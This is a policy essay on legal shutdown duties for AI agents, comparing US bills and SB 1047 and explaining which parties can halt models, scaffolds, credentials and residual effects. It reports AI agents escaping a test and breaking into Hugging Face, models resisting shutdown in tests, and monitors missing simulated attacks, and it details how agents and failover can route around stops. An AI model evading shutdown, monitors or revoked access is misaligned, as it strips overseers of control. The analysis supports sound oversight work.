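# What a legal duty to shut down AI agents should cover

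## The parts of an AI agent and the ways to stop it

A shutdown mandate legally requires a company to be able to stop an AI system, to stop it on a government's order, or both. Legislators and newspapers usually call the means of stopping the system a "kill switch", but that name suits a machine with one owner and one power supply, and AI agents often have several of each. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. It may search a database, run code or pay an invoice, then go on to the next action without waiting for a person.

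Two events in the summer of 2026 made the question pressing. On 12 June, the US government used an export-control directive to make the AI developer Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In July, agents that the developer OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that neither stop relied on a law made for AI. The government used a trade rule, and Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion.

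The phrase "kill switch" combines three questions: what a company must be able to stop, who decides to stop it, and what event permits that decision. Perez separates these and adds a fourth, whose knowledge counts in deciding. This section covers what must be stoppable and discusses the other questions only where they change the answer. For example, a power to give orders only to model developers is of little use for disabling a password that a retailer holds.

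A mandate can also have two parts. A capability duty requires a working means of stopping a system to exist before any emergency. A stop order is a government instruction to a company to restrict or halt a particular system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create both. An order achieves little if the company has built no means of carrying it out, and some evidence suggests that this is the usual problem with agents. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, no stop occurred. Where a stop seemed feasible but did not occur, cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases such as misinformation and fraud mostly lacked the legal authority. The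 exact shares deserve little weight because they rest on language models' judgements about things that did not happen, but the pattern is a reason to settle the capability duty before debating who may give the order.

### How an agent works

The model in an agent is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it to produce outputs, a process called inference. By itself, a model produces only outputs such as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for programmers, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it information and carries out the actions its outputs specify. The scaffold acts through tools, which are outside programs or services such as a browser or a payment system. To use them, it often needs a credential, which is a password, key or token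 that the service accepts as proof of permission.

Suppose a kitchenware retailer uses an agent to keep its shelves stocked. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. Its programmers wrote the scaffold, which runs on a server rented from a cloud company. The model belongs to a developer, which runs it on its own servers and charges the retailer for each request. The agent buys through a supplier's ordering system and pays through a bank, and the scaffold stores an access key for each.

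On Monday morning the scaffold sends the model a block of text containing the task, the stock figures, and a list of tools with the required format for each request. The developer's servers run the model on that text and return a structured request to order 300 kettles. No order is placed until the scaffold checks the request against any spending limit the retailer has set, attaches the supplier key and sends it to the supplier. The supplier's system replies with an order number and an invoice for $9,000. The scaffold adds this reply to the text and sends it all back to the model, which then outputs a request to pay the invoice. The scaffold passes that request to the bank. The loop repeats until the model's output contains no further request or the scaffold reaches a limit.

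The model's output and the action are separate events, which is useful to anyone who wants to stop the agent. As Perez notes, a model that produces a request to send an email has sent nothing; the email goes out only if a program with access to the account executes the request. Output that resists a shutdown likewise has no effect until the scaffold acts on it. The scaffold is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. This works only if the agent cannot alter those controls. If the retailer had given its agent an administrator's password for the cloud account, the agent might be able to start a second copy of its own scaffold.

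Some tools run outside the scaffold. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers and leaves others to the customer's application. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar choice for the models it hosts. So if the purchasing agent compares prices through the developer's web search, the searches run from the developer's computers, and a block on the retailer's server will not stop a search already under way there. To prevent further searches, the retailer can remove the tool from the list it sends with each request.

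### Who can switch off what

Five organisations have a hand in the kettle order, and each has a different set of switches.

| Party | What it can stop | What it cannot stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's answers, for this retailer or for all customers | The scaffold, the keys stored in it, orders already sent |
| Retailer | Its scaffold, its tool list, its use of the keys | The model's work for other customers, payments the bank has completed |
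| Cloud company | The rented server and its connections | A copy of the scaffold on another company's server |
| Supplier | The retailer's account, goods not yet dispatched | Payments, orders placed with other suppliers |
| Bank | The payment key, payments not yet completed | Orders, payments through another bank |

Perez's more general map lists at least six sites at which someone could halt an agent: the model's generation of output, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the scaffold, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the electricity supply. Model providers, deployers, cloud operators, chip makers or regulators, and utilities or data centres control different sites, and none of them can stop the whole system. Acting closer to the hardware does not solve this problem. A power cut stops only the machines on that supply, may corrupt the logs that investigators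 need, and does not cancel an order the agent has already sent to a supplier.

### Five things to stop

Sites are places where a company can act. A legislator also has to specify what the company must stop. For an agent, this could be computation, user access, tools and credentials, network connections, or residual effects. Stopping one of these may not stop the others.

Computation means running the model and the scaffold. If the developer halts inference a minute after the scaffold has sent the bank an instruction to pay $9,000, the model produces nothing more, but the bank still pays. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for the financial technology trade, warns that cutting the computing power may prevent the model's next response but leave earlier actions in motion. Different parties also control the model and the scaffold. If the developer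 halts only the model, the scaffold keeps running and may retry its request every few seconds. Halting only the scaffold leaves the model running for every other customer.

A narrower measure is to withdraw user access, meaning a particular customer's ability to use the system. The developer can close the retailer's account without disrupting thousands of uninvolved businesses. But the scaffold still holds working credentials for the bank and the supplier, and if the retailer's programmers built it to work with more than one model, it can send the same text to another developer's model and continue buying.

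Taking away an agent's tools and credentials limits what it can do. If the retailer cancels the supplier key, the purchasing agent's next order fails. But the model and scaffold are still running, and Perez observes that an agent's program may then retry, substitute another tool or find another route. If the purchasing agent can also send email, it may write to the supplier's sales desk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from the permanent removal of its identity and entitlements. It warns that an identity whose access has only been revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, which makes it a dormant threat. It is also not obvious when to revoke access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates revocation as harder for agents than for departing staff, because the reasons for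 it include a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of calls.

Network isolation blocks a system's connections to other computers, though the system itself may keep running. It works even if nobody knows which keys the agent holds. After the cloud company cuts off the rented server, the scaffold keeps running there, with the keys in its memory and a queue of unsent requests that may go out as soon as someone restores the connection. Isolation also has no effect on anything the agent set up elsewhere. If the agent placed a weekly repeat order for kettles last month, the supplier will keep sending them because the order is stored on the supplier's computers.

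That repeat order is a residual effect, which is anything an agent started or left behind that continues after the agent has stopped. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists typical ones: work the agent has delegated to another agent, actions it has scheduled, programs it has launched, and saved instructions or altered settings that affect other systems later. Stopping the agent can even trigger a new task, if a program is waiting to start one when the agent's regular signal ceases. Lu is writing about safety tests, where the testers control most of the surroundings, but still warns that a shutdown may not undo a change in another organisation's system. A retailer has far less control over its bank. Dealing only with residual effects is not enough either. If the retailer cancels the repeat order but leaves the agent running, the next turn of the loop will show too few kettles in stock,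 and the model may well request another order.

Combining measures helps, but it can still leave some of an agent's work in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent's work has created a reservation with an outside provider and placed a message in a queue. The person in charge cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's original token, and sees that the local process has ended. All three reports are true, but none covers the message already in the queue. A worker program on another machine can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. In the retailer's case, the supplier has set aside 300 kettles, and a message confirming the purchase is waiting for a freight company's software to read it.

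### Throttling, pausing, shutting down and deleting

Stopping also comes in degrees. Throttling slows a system by limiting how many requests the model answers or how much computing power it gets. A purchasing agent that placed forty orders an hour might place two when throttled, which gives a person time to read them, but a bad order can still go through.

Pausing, or suspending, halts the agent, and the scaffold saves the text so far and the list of unfinished tasks so that the loop can continue from there. This is the easiest stop to reverse and therefore the easiest to order on weak evidence. But if the agent is paused after placing the order and before paying, the supplier is left with an unpaid invoice, and an agent that resumes after a week may act on last week's prices unless the scaffold fetches new ones.

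A shutdown ends the running processes, and the system stays off until someone deliberately restarts it. It can apply to one agent or to a whole model. If the retailer shuts down its purchasing agent, some of its shelves go empty. The developer would affect far more people by shutting down the model, because every customer's agent would lose access to it at once, including any that a hospital or a power company relies on.

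Deletion destroys a model's weights. A complete shutdown doesn't require this, because a company can take the model out of service and keep the file. Once the last copy is gone, nobody can run the model or examine it to find out what went wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company that receives a stop order to preserve the weights, so a shutdown under such an order could not include deletion. Orders to delete models do exist, and Perez counts them among the powers that courts and agencies already have, but they bind only their recipients. If a developer has published the weights, other people may have copies, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model again.

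## What current bills and government rules say must be shut down

Three bills in the U.S. Congress would require AI developers to be able to stop their systems or let the government order a stop: the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act in the House, and the AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate. Congress has not passed any of them. California's legislature passed a shutdown duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. These proposals mostly cover what a developer controls, which is whether the model runs and whether customers can access it. They cover much less of what a purchasing agent holds or leaves behind, such as a key to a supplier's ordering system or a weekly order for kettles.

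### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, gives the most detail about what a company must be able to stop. It would put the secretary of homeland security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

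- stop inference;
- terminate user access;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut down the technology.

Suspension by account or pattern of use is the most selective of these. A developer could close one retailer's account, or block every customer whose requests look like attempts to break into other companies' servers, while all other customers keep their access. A risk that someone will break the law or the developer's terms of service is enough for a suspension, even without the threat of a disaster.

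The bill does not define "shut down". American courts usually presume that each item in a statutory list adds something, and the bill lists stopping inference separately, so "shut down" should mean more than that. The bill defines an AI system to include AI itself and any "system, software, hardware, tool, or other utility" that operates autonomously by using AI. A scaffold fits that description, so shutting down an AI system might include stopping its scaffold. On this reading, a developer that sells a complete purchasing agent would have to be able to halt the agent's scaffold as well as its model.

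It is less clear whether the bill covers a scaffold that a retailer's own programmers wrote. The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The retailer spent far less, although the developer of the model inside its agent may have spent that much. Even if the scaffold counts as part of the covered technology, the model's developer has no way to shut it down.

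The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention credentials, network connections or unfinished actions. Some summaries say that it covers network or tool access, but the access that companies must be able to cut off is users' access to the AI system, not the system's own access to banks, suppliers or the internet. The word "tool" occurs only in the definition of an AI system. Loose wording by the bill's supporters may have encouraged the mistake. A statement in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, refers to developers keeping the ability to "contain or shut down" their most powerful systems. Containing an agent would normally include isolating it from a network, but the bill does not require this.

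The provision that could best fill the gap is a separate list of graduated measures, which the secretary must consider when writing the rules. A company might throttle a system by limiting its inference rate, user access or computing power. It might also disable or restrict a capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not define "capability" here, and calling outside tools is plainly something an agent can do, so a rule could require developers to be able to turn off tool use. The model would then still answer questions but return no more structured requests. The purchasing agent would place no new orders, while customers who use the model only to draft text would hardly notice.

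Even on this reading, the secretary must consider the graduated measures but need not adopt any of them. Disabling a capability also changes only the developer's technology, so the supplier's key would still work if the retailer's scaffold switched to another developer's model. The measure about backup systems comes closer to addressing what depends on an agent, but it is meant to keep an operation running and would not cancel the repeat order for kettles. If Congress wants developers to be able to cut off tools, it would do better to say so and to specify who must revoke the keys.

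### Who the bill covers and when the government could act

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only if the computing used to develop a system cost more than $100 million at the going US rate for cloud computing. The company must also offer the technology to outsiders, for example through a programming interface or hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The secretary would update these definitions annually.

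The kitchenware retailer is not covered, because it does not sell access to a model. A large software company that builds agents on somebody else's model might be covered, because the bill includes companies that operate a system incorporating the technology. A developer that publishes its model's weights and earns less than $500 million from the model would not be covered, however many people run copies. When revising the definitions, however, the secretary must consider how a developer releases its weights.

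Before issuing a stop order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
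- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the orders too narrowly, as available when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. Only the item about deaths and economic damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control item has no threshold of seriousness. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but the general wording is much wider. It might cover a purchasing agent that bought from an unapproved supplier against its instructions. The main protection against overreaction is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

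The secretary can give an order only after an incident, but the graduated measures are meant for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk of one. A company might therefore have to be able to throttle a system before the government could order it to.

An order may include any of the four required actions, and the wording allows others. The secretary could perhaps order a developer to revoke keys it had issued, even if the rules had not required the developer to have a way to revoke them.

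On receiving an order, the company must preserve the system's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system is running), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The secretary would then verify this through audits, telemetry, on-site inspections or other forensic review. But if the order was to stop inference, an inspector would check only whether inference had stopped. The company could truthfully confirm that it had complied even if a queued message, like the one in Zhu and Wang's example, still turned a reservation into a purchase.

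A company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Trivial violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

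Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though in a more favourable House, where his party has elected him caucus chair. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but that it is not yet clear what form any AI legislation will take.

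### Incidents that begin in a test

An event counts as a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack or provoke a system to find its faults. They may give a model an incentive to resist shutdown, then try to shut it down. Without this exclusion, a company that found a fault this way would have to report it to the government within 15 days and might receive a stop order. That would give companies a reason to test less, or less rigorously.

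The difficulty arises when an agent escapes the test. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods. It does not define "other structured testing" or require that it take place in a controlled environment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were attacking another company's real servers. Their environment was no longer controlled, so one could argue that the red-teaming had ended. But what they were doing still sounds like structured testing on any ordinary reading, because OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, is that the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation".

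The meaning of "outside" is still open to argument. If it refers to the activity, the exclusion covers the whole episode, because all of it was part of the test. But the intrusion counts if "outside" refers to the place, since it happened on Hugging Face's computers. The second reading better fits a law about loss of control, but a company facing a possible shutdown would have a strong reason to argue for the first in court. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the controlled environment.

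Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would cover the model involved in the July breach, because the bill covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released that model. The text supports covering unreleased models somewhat more than this suggests, because offering a system to outsiders is part of the test for a covered company, while a covered technology has to meet only the computing-cost test. A developer that qualifies through its commercial models might therefore have to be able to stop an unreleased one too. The developer's lawyers could argue that the definition of a covered company refers throughout to "such technology", and so ties the company's duties to the products it sells.

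The drafters probably did not have the breach in mind when they wrote these definitions. Lieu's copy of the bill is stamped 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after that disclosure.

### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the secretary of commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, but it would not require companies to build the means of stopping one. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with large revenues and budgets would have heavier reporting and auditing duties, but a company of any size could receive an emergency order.

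Because the orders cover development and internal use, they could apply to an agent that does damage before any customer has access to it. Section 8 also has no exclusion for testing. The bill's definition of the safety incidents that developers must deal with makes an allowance for evaluations, but only for deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. If OpenAI's agents had posed a sufficient danger in July, the secretary could have restricted OpenAI's use of the model without first deciding whether the test was over.

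The danger would have to be very great. The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property loss or damage, in a single incident. The model must also be involved in a particular way:

- by providing help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
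- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the secretary could issue an order before the harm occurred. A break-in that did modest damage could justify an order if it gave good reason to expect far greater harm.

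The procedure has two stages. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination of risk. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, and would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not reissue it without materially different facts. A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding would have to include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order would lapse after 90 days, but the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

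A developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the application. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could suspend it only on constitutional grounds. A company might therefore have to keep a model switched off for six weeks before a judge examined the evidence. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a new violation. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.

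Orders under the FRONTIER Act could be more flexible than the phrase "suspending or restricting" suggests. The secretary could limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or make it depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, an order might let a developer keep running a model for written answers but forbid running it as an agent with an open internet connection or with keys to a payment system. Section 8 doesn't mention tools or networks, but this power comes closer to covering them than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. However, such an order would only prohibit certain uses, and a developer could obey it quickly only if it had already built a way to disconnect its agents. Section 4 requires a large developer's published safety framework to include a process for responding to critical safety incidents, but not a working means of shutdown.

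An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them in the restricted activity. A cloud company that continued to host a suspended model might fall into that last group. The retailer seems less likely to, because its scaffold just stops receiving answers when the developer stops serving the model. Section 8 gives the secretary no power to make an uninvolved retailer cancel its keys or repeat orders.

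An order also covers altered versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. A developer therefore could not escape a suspension by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. But if the developer had already published the weights, the order would not bind others who had downloaded them.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The government could no longer use other laws for that purpose, such as export controls of the kind it used against Anthropic in June.

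The same provision conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would make other federal restrictions on these grounds unenforceable unless the law authorising them expressly refers to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could challenge a homeland security order by arguing that it really rested on imminent catastrophic risk. An order that responded only to a completed incident would be more likely to survive. The two bills could complement each other, since one has the detailed capability duty and the other has the more careful procedure for orders, but Congress would need to add a clause linking them.

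Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September; Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the floor.

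The main change under discussion concerns state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include a duty to be able to shut a system down, so states might remain free to create one. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a version that would let states keep more protective laws, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

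### The AI Emergency Button Act

A search found neither the text of Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act nor that of Representative Kean's House version, so the best available guide is press reports of what Kennedy says about the bill. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he says that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and that the company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. By his account, the bill has a capability duty but no stop order, the opposite of section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

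The reports differ on what the switch must stop. Kennedy's own words refer to a model. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes mechanisms AI laboratories could use to slow down or halt "their own AI agents". If the duty covers the model, a developer could comply by building a way to stop inference, which would leave every customer's scaffold running. If it covers the laboratory's own agents, the developer might have to be able to halt the scaffold of the agents it sells, but the duty might not cover the purchasing agent the retailer built itself. Neither report mentions credentials, network connections or actions already under way.

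On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Anews reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is hard to answer without knowing how the bill defines an advanced model and whether it places duties on anyone other than the model's seller. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause delay.

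### California's definition of a full shutdown

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

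The definition settles two points that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves open. It expressly includes training, when a developer may already be letting a model run code and use tools. It also covers only what the developer controls, so a developer would not have broken the law because a stranger was running a downloaded copy. A "full" shutdown could therefore leave many copies in use. Like the federal bills, SB 1047 concerned the model, and its definition did not mention an agent's scaffold, its keys or the tasks it had started elsewhere.

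SB 1047 went further than the federal bills in one respect. It would have required operators of large computing clusters, as well as developers, to be able to shut models down. Operators would have needed the ability to promptly cut off the resources a customer was using to train or operate models, if that customer had bought enough computing power to train a covered model. This would be valuable if a developer could not or would not stop its own model. It would be little use against the purchasing agent, because the retailer's scaffold needs only a small rented server, and the model answering its requests may run in a different company's data centre.

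### The texts compared

In the table below, "possible" means that the wording does not name the object, but a regulator could probably cover it with a rule or order.

| What must stop | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Emergency Button Act, from press reports | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Named: stop inference, shut down | Named as development, deployment and internal use | Some means of halting a model or agent | Named: training and operation, plus customers' resources in large clusters |
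| User access | Named: for everyone, or by account, user or pattern of use | Possible: limits on particular people or channels of access | Not mentioned | Not named, but ends when the model stops |
| Tools and credentials | Possible for tool use, as a "capability"; credentials not named | Possible: limits on particular uses | Not mentioned | Not named |
| Network connections | Not named | Possible: a required safeguard | Not mentioned | Not named |
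| Residual effects | Not named; the secretary must consider moving dependent operations to a backup | Not named | Not mentioned | Not named |

Some government rules outside the United States describe the system more fully. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The Australian government's technical standard for its own agencies has an addendum on AI agents that names their processes, memory and tools. Memory matters because an agent may save instructions for itself. If an employee halts the purchasing agent but does not delete the note in its memory that kettles are running low, the next agent to read the note may order more.

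The Australian standard can be so specific partly because it addresses the organisations that deploy agents. An agency that deploys an agent can usually find its processes, clear its memory and remove its tools. The American bills place their duties mainly on developers, and a developer serving thousands of customers often cannot see those things. The standard does not bind private companies, so it would not apply to the retailer in the kettle example. To cover that case, a shutdown law would need to require the retailer to know which keys its agent holds and to be able to cancel them.

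## Stopping the computation: inference, servers and chips

All the proposals in the table above would stop computation in some form, and a legislator might reasonably ask whether a mandate needs to cover anything else. The best case for a mandate limited to computation is an argument with four premises:

1. Every action an agent takes needs inference.
2. All of that inference runs on machines the order reaches.
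3. The stop comes before the harm.
4. Nothing the agent left behind acts on its own.

If all four are true, halting the computation prevents the harm. Nobody would have to find out which keys the purchasing agent holds or which suppliers it has written to. An inspector could check compliance by sending the model a request and seeing whether it responds.

The premise about inference is close to true by definition, since a scaffold has nothing to carry out until the model produces a request. One output can still lead to many actions, as when an agent sets up a weekly order, but that problem concerns what the agent leaves behind. Whether a stop comes in time depends largely on how soon someone notices the trouble. A law on computation can do much to make the premise about machines true. An order can stop a machine only if it binds someone who knows the machine is running the model and can stop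 it.

### Five levels of stopping

The mildest measure is to refuse requests. The developer changes a setting in the software that receives them, and the retailer's scaffold then gets an error message instead of the model's next output. This can take effect within seconds if the developer has built the control in advance. The developer can block one account or all of them, but it can single out a group of users only if it knows who belongs to it. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article for British businesses, notes that the US directive of June covered even foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Someone can easily reverse a refusal by changing the setting back, and the retailer can evade it by opening another account. The model is also still loaded on the servers, so the developer's employees and internal agents may be able to keep using it.

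Ending the model's processes goes further. A process is a running program, and a large service runs many copies of its model as separate processes. An engineer can end one in seconds, but this also cuts off every other customer whose request it was handling. Another copy may then start automatically, because large services usually have management software that counts the running copies and replaces any that stop. The engineer therefore also has to set the required number of copies to zero.

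The retailer can end its scaffold's processes the same way, if it has prepared to. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent Kiteworks had forecast.

If a developer can't or won't act, a cloud company can withdraw the servers. This may take minutes if the company's records show which servers the developer rents. It takes longer if the order goes to a company that only provides the building, because that company can see cabinets and power meters but not which programs its tenants run. Anything else running on the withdrawn servers stops too, including the developer's unrelated products. The developer can restart by renting servers from someone else and reloading the weights, which is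 harder for a model that needs hundreds of scarce chips than for a scaffold that needs one small server.

Cutting the power requires the least knowledge of what is running. The data centre's operator or the electricity company can do it, but data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts, so an order to the electricity company alone might have no effect for hours. Once the backup supplies are also off, everything in the building stops. A-Team Insight warns that in finance this could include trading systems, the settlement of completed trades and market data. Operators who have not worked out which programs depend on which machines may have to choose between that damage and leaving a dangerous system running. When the power returns, the servers restart and launch whatever their settings specify, which may include the model.

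The last level is the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would need a licence to run. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a chip without valid authorisation would not work, so whoever issued the licences could stop it by withholding one. How quickly the chip stopped would depend on the design. If licences lasted 30 days and the issuer could not cancel them early, a chip could run for up to 30 days after the decision to stop it. Every job on the chip would then stop, including harmless ones. The owner could restart it by getting a new licence or defeating the licence check.

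With licensed chips, the issuer could stop a chip without knowing where it is or who has it. But the technology is not ready for a stop order to rely on. Axios reports that versions of it already exist, and that the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to these chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip contained the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would keep running. An issuer able to switch off most of the world's advanced chips would also be a tempting target for attackers, and many governments would not want another government to hold that power.

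### Stopping without the model's cooperation

Some models have interfered with being shut down in tests, according to research reported in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. A law should therefore require a shutdown method that works whatever the model outputs. Telling an agent to stop is a sensible first step in everyday use, but it should not satisfy the capability duty.

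Controls at any of the five levels can meet this standard if the agent cannot alter them. A developer that uses agents to manage its own servers would therefore have to prevent those agents from accessing the stopping controls and the passwords for them.

The alarm that triggers a stop needs the same scrutiny. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed its procedure so that an AI monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task, and alerts staff to apparent danger. According to Axios, staff must then pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default because it requires a pause when staff are unsure. But the monitor works well only if the chain of thought reflects what the agent is doing, so it depends on the agent's cooperation.

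Monitors also miss misbehaviour. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results are weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. They suggest, though, that a law should not accept a shutdown mechanism that only a monitor can trigger. A person who notices the problem another way, such as through a supplier's call about an unusually large order, also needs to be able to trigger it.

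### One service in many data centres

A popular model usually runs in many data centres because one building may not have enough chips for every customer, a nearby site can answer faster, and the service can keep running if one site floods. Software called a load balancer sends each request to a site with room for it and keeps checking that every site is responding. If a site stops responding, the load balancer sends that site's requests elsewhere, which is called failover. Other software can start extra copies of the model at the remaining sites if requests pile up. All this normally happens without anyone's approval.

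The software that reroutes requests when a flood closes a data centre does the same when a government lawfully shuts one down. Suppose the developer serves its model from London, Dublin and Virginia, and the British government orders the London site to close. The load balancer sends the retailer's requests to Dublin, and the purchasing agent orders its kettles after a barely noticeable delay. A-Team Insight says that an application that loses a British data centre may only slow down while backup systems start.

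A developer that wants to stop the whole service must first disable the software that would undo the stop. It suspends failover and automatic restarts, sets the number of copies to zero at every site and ends the running processes. It then sends test requests from outside to confirm that nothing responds. If it instead closed the sites one by one, each would pass its work to the next until the last one closed, and automatic restarts might restart the first.

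The company that receives the order may be unable to suspend failover, because the software that decides where copies run, known as the control plane, may be in another country. The operator of a London building, for example, can't turn off failover that an American developer manages from California. A mandate should put this duty on whoever runs the control plane, usually the developer or its cloud company. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to be able to stop inference covers every site in principle, but a developer that tests a shutdown at only one site might never discover that failover restarts the copies at another. The rules should therefore require tests across the whole service.

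Some backups are worth keeping, because a hospital that depends on a suspended model may need to move to an earlier version. The rules could forbid automatic transfer to another copy of the suspended model but allow transfer to a different model.

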